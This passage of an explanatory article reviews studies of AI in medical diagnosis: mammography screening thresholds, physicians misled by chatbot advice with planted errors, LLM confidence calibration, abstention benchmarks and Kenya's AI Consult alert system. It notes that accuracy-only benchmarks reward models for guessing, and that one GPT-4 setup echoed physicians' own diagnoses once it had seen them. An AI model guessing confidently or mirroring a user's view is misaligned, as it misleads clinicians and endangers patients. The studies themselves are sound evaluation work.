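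In the Spanish trial, standard double reading could still catch a cancer in an examination that the software had classed as low-risk. Routine use would lack this check, and is now legal in the European Union for one product. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, writes that Vara received clearance in September 2026 for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. For those mammograms, safety depends entirely on the threshold for "normal". At least one radiologist still reads all the others, according to Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026).

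### Thresholds that had to be reset on site

Thresholds can quickly prove wrong at a new site. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) evaluated a Google system that the National Health Service might use in place of the second reader. On past mammograms from 115,973 women, the system found 54.1% of the cancers detected within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The system's specificity was slightly lower.

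The team then ran the system silently at 12 London sites in two screening services in the winter of 2023–24, so its results affected nobody's care. The researchers had set the thresholds using older mammograms from the same services, but had to change them after about two weeks.

| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
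| AI, reset threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The aim was to keep the AI's recall rate at most two percentage points above the first reader's. After the reset, the AI only just met this target at the first service, and at the second its rate was still 5.3 points above the reader's.

Kelly and colleagues blame changes over the roughly eight years between the two sets of mammograms. The services had begun to use a newer X-ray machine. In the older data, the system had already recalled 10.9% of women imaged on that machine, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. Human readers had also become more selective, and the mix of patients varied from week to week.

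Moving the threshold helped because the system still ranked mammograms as well as before. If the ranking had worsened, as it did for Sadib and colleagues' thyroid model on unfamiliar images, a new threshold could have restored the recall rate but not the accuracy. Kelly and colleagues expect that large changes in imaging may require retraining.

An oversensitive threshold also creates more work for arbitrators, who settle disagreements between readers, and the extra false alarms give them more reason to dismiss the AI. In a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from two NHS centres. They overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some correct recalls of women whose cancers were otherwise found only later.

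Some abstentions have technical causes unrelated to the model's confidence. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a trial in Aberdeen in which a coding error kept 29% of women's images from reaching the AI. The system then left 10% of those it received unread because they failed to meet its technical criteria. A screening service that replaces a reader with software still needs enough staff to read such cases.

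PRAIM had no comparable trouble with its thresholds. Vara had used German screening data to choose thresholds that would tag 60% of examinations as normal. The actual share was 56.7%, even though the company updated its models three times during the study. Vara also monitored the predictions in real time.

This kind of monitoring catches excess recalls much more easily than cancers wrongly tagged as normal. The London team noticed within two weeks that it was recalling too many women. By contrast, a site that screens 20,000 women a year would tag about 11,300 examinations as normal, and at PRAIM's overall rate radiologists would find about two cancers among them. If the threshold drifted and the number of cancers doubled to four, nobody could tell the increase from chance. If nobody read those examinations, the cancers would be found only when the women developed symptoms or returned for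 their next screening.

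## Chatbots that give physicians wrong advice, and whether they can decline

Vara's software gives each mammogram a score, so the company can set thresholds and leave uncertain examinations unlabelled. Chatbots answer in prose, usually without a score, and their wrong answers can be as fluent as their right ones.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, tested how wrong chatbot advice affects diagnosis. The 44 participating physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult their usual references and, if they wished, ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations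 for three of the cases.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures average all six cases. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the wrong advice lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

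Gaube and colleagues had suggested that doctors might rely less on wrong advice if they received it only on request. In this trial the advice was optional, and wrong advice still did harm. The 20 hours of training did not prevent this, but because the trial had no untrained group, it is unknown whether the training helped. The trial also had no group without advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of wrong recommendations with the loss of correct ones.

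The trial used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced several times. The researchers wrote the errors themselves and measured how physicians responded to them, so the model's age matters less than it would in a study of how often chatbots give wrong answers. Current models probably give fewer.

### Whether the source of the advice matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected in *NEJM AI* in 2026 that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so the effect may not be automation bias. Whether they are right depends partly on the definition. The trial is good evidence of automation bias if the term means accepting automated advice without enough checking. But it cannot show automation bias if the term implies trusting a machine more than a colleague or a textbook, because nobody in the trial received the same errors from another source.

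The missing control group would read the same recommendations, errors included, but believe that an experienced physician had written them. If its scores fell as far as the ChatGPT group's, the objection would be correct. A larger fall in the ChatGPT group would suggest an effect specific to AI.

Gaube and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment had most of this design. It supports the objection, because the label on the advice made no significant difference to accuracy, but it could have missed a considerable difference. Based on the standard errors in its statistical model, the effect of wrong advice could have been up to 40% weaker under one label than the other for radiologists, and almost 60% weaker for the other doctors.

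The result may also not carry over to chatbots. Gaube and colleagues' participants had never used the fictitious AI, whereas many physicians have now had good or bad experiences with ChatGPT. Swapping the label on the advice also wouldn't show whether physicians believe ChatGPT because it writes well, since they would then believe the same text from a colleague. To test that, a researcher would have to vary the writing style.

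Doctors may follow a chatbot's wrong advice because they trust machines too much, or because any plausible text can mislead them. The harm to patients is the same, but the remedy differs. If doctors trust machines too much, courses on the weaknesses of AI make sense. Otherwise, it would be more useful to mark or withhold the wrong advice.

### Mistakes that physicians and the chatbot share

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used a different control, in which the AI made suggestions that the physicians did not see. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients while an assistant, also running on GPT-4o, listened and kept a list of likely diagnoses. The software randomly showed or hid the list and recorded it either way, so the researchers could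 count how often physicians made the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its suggestions.

The assistant helped overall. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was right in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. The table covers only their first diagnosis. Its last row was calculated by subtracting the study's counts, assuming that every physician who was right when the assistant was right gave the same diagnosis as the assistant.

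| | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right: physician gave the same diagnosis | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Assistant wrong: physician gave the same diagnosis | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Assistant wrong: physician was right | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

Physicians gave the suggested wrong diagnosis 57% of the time when they saw the suggestion and 40% of the time when it was hidden, so most of the matches were probably not overreliance. A study without hidden suggestions would have reported that physicians accepted 57% of the wrong ones. After adjustment, the difference was 17 points (interval −2.7 to 36.8, P = .09), which could be due to chance.

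The last row makes overreliance a more likely explanation. About 30% of physicians gave some other wrong diagnosis whether or not they saw the assistant's mistake, so the additional diagnoses that matched the mistake seem to have replaced right answers. However, the counts are small, and the consultations are not independent because each physician contributed 20.

Showing a suggestion raised agreement with it by 18 points when the suggestion was right and by 17 when it was wrong. People followed the model about equally in both cases, as in the Serengeti experiment. The model improved their diagnoses because it was right more often than wrong.

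Cusacovich and colleagues also report that the assistant raised accuracy most in the hardest quarter of cases, by 43.9 points, and lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter. Part of this pattern may be an artefact of how they classed the cases. They counted a case as easy if unassisted physicians had done well on it, so some "easy" cases were ones where those physicians had been lucky, which would make the assisted group look worse by comparison. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

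### Whether the physician or the AI goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, tested the order in which clinicians and AI give their opinions. Seventy US physicians worked through written cases using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. The other answered first using ordinary references, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI also compared the two opinions and critiqued each diagnosis.

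Physicians scored 75% with ordinary references alone, 82% when they saw the AI's opinion after forming their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was a statistically significant difference.

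The trial cannot show which order would protect physicians from a wrong recommendation, so the advice that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis first may still hold despite this result. The trial included no planted errors, and the AI was more accurate than the physicians were alone, so whichever order made them follow it more would raise their scores. Even so, when the AI gave the second opinion, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases, though they rose in 52.

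Whether the physician or the AI went first also affected the AI's analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when it had already received the physician's answers. A physician who mentions a suspected diagnosis before asking for a second opinion may therefore get agreement that adds no new evidence. Software could prevent this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, then showing the analysis only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis.

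All of these physicians worked on invented cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in live care, looked for signs that physicians were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely tell the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct adoption, but it mainly rules out wholesale copying, because a physician who accepted one wrong diagnosis a day would still write notes much like everyone else's.

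### Three measures of a chatbot's confidence

A chatbot needs a usable measure of confidence to withhold its doubtful answers. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties. After each answer, they used a second prompt to ask the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

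They then sorted the answers into bands of similar confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 95% on 100 questions, of which it gets 85 right, and 70% on another 100, of which it gets 68 right. The gaps are 10 and 2 percentage points, so the average is 6.

| Model | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
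|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |

GPT-4o, the model used in both Qazi's and Cusacovich's trials, had the largest gap. The newer models did better. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. The gap varied by specialty, from 4.1 points for skin conditions to 14.1 points for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

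A 10-point gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can come from underconfidence, as when its confidence is 80% and it is right 90% of the time. Boie and colleagues' claim that such a gap means at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong therefore does not follow. A small gap doesn't show that a model can abstain well either, because a well-calibrated model can still have similar confidence in its right and wrong answers.

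A second method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers are pulmonary embolism, the confidence is 80%. This method takes more computing and fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, as the small models in Saketos and colleagues' experiments often did.

The third method estimates confidence from token probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. In free text, the same diagnosis can be worded in several ways, and each wording has its own probability. If a model gives "pneumonia" a 35% chance, "heart failure" 30%, "congestive heart failure" 25% and "cardiac failure" 10%, the most likely wording is "pneumonia",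 even though the three terms for heart failure add up to 65%.

In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) avoid this problem by training a model to assign a probability directly to each answer on a list it is given. They compared this with a version of the same model that wrote its answers as text. In three of four kinds of task, the list version was about as accurate, and one measure of the mismatch between probability and accuracy was 9 to 126 times lower. The text version did better in the fourth, counting cells. The list version also had more detailed training, which may explain some of the improvement. Its probabilities must add up to 100%, so if the patient's disease isn't on the list, the model has to divide all of its confidence among wrong answers.

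Hospitals may not be able to use every method. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, for example, does not release token probabilities for its reasoning models.

### Exams that reward guessing

Machcha and colleagues tested whether models abstain when they should. They took multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams and a clinical question bank, and made four versions of each:

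1. the original question;
2. the original with an added option to abstain;
3. the question without the details needed to answer it;
4. the incomplete question with the option to abstain.

Uncertainty was measured by the number of answers in the model's conformal prediction sets. Adding the option to abstain increased uncertainty much more than removing the essential details did. Even accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain, and neither using larger models nor prompting for step-by-step reasoning helped consistently.

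A physician should become much less sure of a diagnosis without the decisive test result. A model whose confidence barely falls in the same situation has little basis for declining to answer. The effect of adding an option to abstain is harder to interpret, because an extra answer choice can enlarge the model's set of candidate answers even if the model is no less sure about the medicine. A model that abstains more on questions with no information missing may also be withholding correct answers.

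Boie and colleagues found that the larger GPT-5 models were better calibrated than the smaller ones, while Machcha and colleagues found that size did not consistently improve abstention. These findings are compatible because a model may give a reasonable confidence estimate when asked for one and still choose a diagnosis when the question calls for it. Separate software that withholds answers below a confidence threshold may therefore work better than relying on the model to decline.

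Models may guess partly because of how developers test them. Machcha and colleagues point out that leading medical benchmarks score only accuracy. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions with four options each. If it abstains on the other 20, it scores 80. If it guesses, it can expect five more right answers and a score of 85. The benchmark treats the 15 wrong answers the same as abstentions, though in a clinic they could be wrong diagnoses.

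Under Chow's rule, such a benchmark penalizes an abstention as much as an error, so *c* is 1, the threshold for answering is zero, and the model should always answer. A benchmark that subtracted a point for each wrong answer would give the guessing model 85 − 15 = 70 and the abstaining model 80. With that penalty, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The benchmark would have to subtract four points for each wrong answer to raise the threshold to 80%. Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy alone will tend to keep the ones that guess.

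Training can also reward abstention directly. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is missing. In one medical example, other models assumed details the question did not give and chose a diagnosis, while this model pointed out the missing information. This is more useful than a bare refusal because a physician can then ask the patient or order a test. But these benchmarks test models without clinicians, who may still undertreat after an abstention, as they did in the Michigan study.

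### A traffic light for the chatbot's own advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial by Qazi's team, which tested a confidence flag as a remedy for the harm found in the first. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. This time both groups received the errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a confidence flag consisting of a percentage and a coloured light.

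The percentage was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between, according to a website that reproduces the trial's registry entry (Syfrah, 2026). For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 60%, 75% and 90% would average 75%, and the light would be red.

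Physicians who saw the flag scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the first trial, though the two trials used different models and physicians. The flag also worked better than Zhang and colleagues' flag, perhaps because it came from other models that could detect an error the physician had missed.

However, planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to recognise. The researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's advice, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. A real ChatGPT error may come from a misleading case or a common gap in training data, and the other models could share it and turn the light green. A trial with errors that ChatGPT made by itself would be more realistic. The physicians also saw the general accuracy figure and the light together, so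 the trial cannot separate their effects.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a traffic-light system called AI Consult with real patients (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Its users are clinical officers, who provide most primary care in Kenya after three years of training and a one-year internship.

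AI Consult works in the background of the electronic record. When a clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to another, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds:

- Green means that it found no concerns, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, and the clinician can choose whether to read them.
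- Red means a safety-critical concern, and the clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

The instructions to GPT-4o define the colours in words, with examples, and set no numerical threshold between them. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history triggered red alerts too often, so Penda's team made the instructions more lenient. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert.

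In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the others, it ran without showing them anything. Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7 fewer per 100 visits). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

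At first, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an alert still red, which it called the "left in red" rate. In the first month, this rate was only slightly lower than in the group that saw no alerts. It fell substantially after managers coached clinicians and showed each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. This is a sensible response when clinicians ignore good advice, but the rate also counts any alerts they were right to dismiss, so trying to lower it could encourage overreliance if the alerts became less accurate.

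A randomised trial followed, without special incentives to use the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in the summer of 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026).

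Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

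Clinical notes improved more clearly. An expert panel was more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when clinicians had the tool. Some of this improvement may be limited to the notes, because clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into them.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 918 of them safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the panel considered 716 of their 1,000 decisions unjustified. Even if the other 82 alerts all led to unjustified decisions, 634 of the 716 involved alerts the panel had judged safe and appropriate, so underreliance on red alerts was much more common than overreliance.

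This review leaves out errors the tool missed. A clinician who sees a green tick beside a wrong diagnosis may become more confident in it, just as a "normal" tag may reassure a radiologist. To measure this effect, the panel would have to find the mistakes in visits marked green and compare how often clinicians corrected them with and without the tick.

### Severity is not confidence

Qazi's flag and AI Consult use the same colours for different purposes.

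| | Qazi and colleagues' flag | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| What the colour rates | The AI's recommendation | The clinician's recorded work |
| What red means | Other models doubt the recommendation | The AI sees a serious risk to the patient |
| What the clinician should do | Be more sceptical of the AI | Reconsider their own decision |

A clinician who moved from one system to the other could therefore respond to red in exactly the wrong way.

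Korom and colleagues say AI Consult's red covers cases with either a high probability or a high severity of harm. A 5% chance that a feverish child has meningitis and a 95% chance that a prescription is unnecessary could therefore both warrant a red alert. In the first case, the clinician should probably examine or refer the child even though the AI is unlikely to be right about the diagnosis. In the second, the clinician can weigh the AI's confidence against their own. The colour does not distinguish the two cases, and GPT-4o assigns it without using any of the three measures of confidence.

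The alert could give severity and confidence separately, for example "Possible meningitis. Unlikely, but dangerous to miss." The stated likelihood would need the same calibration checks as any other confidence flag, and GPT-4o had the worst calibration of the six models that Boie and colleagues tested.

AI Consult's three colours also give it no clear way to abstain. It can request missing vital signs, but if the notes are complete and the model still can't assess the case, it has to choose green, yellow or red. A grey mark labelled "Unable to assess this diagnosis" would at least keep the clinician from mistaking the model's uncertainty for approval.
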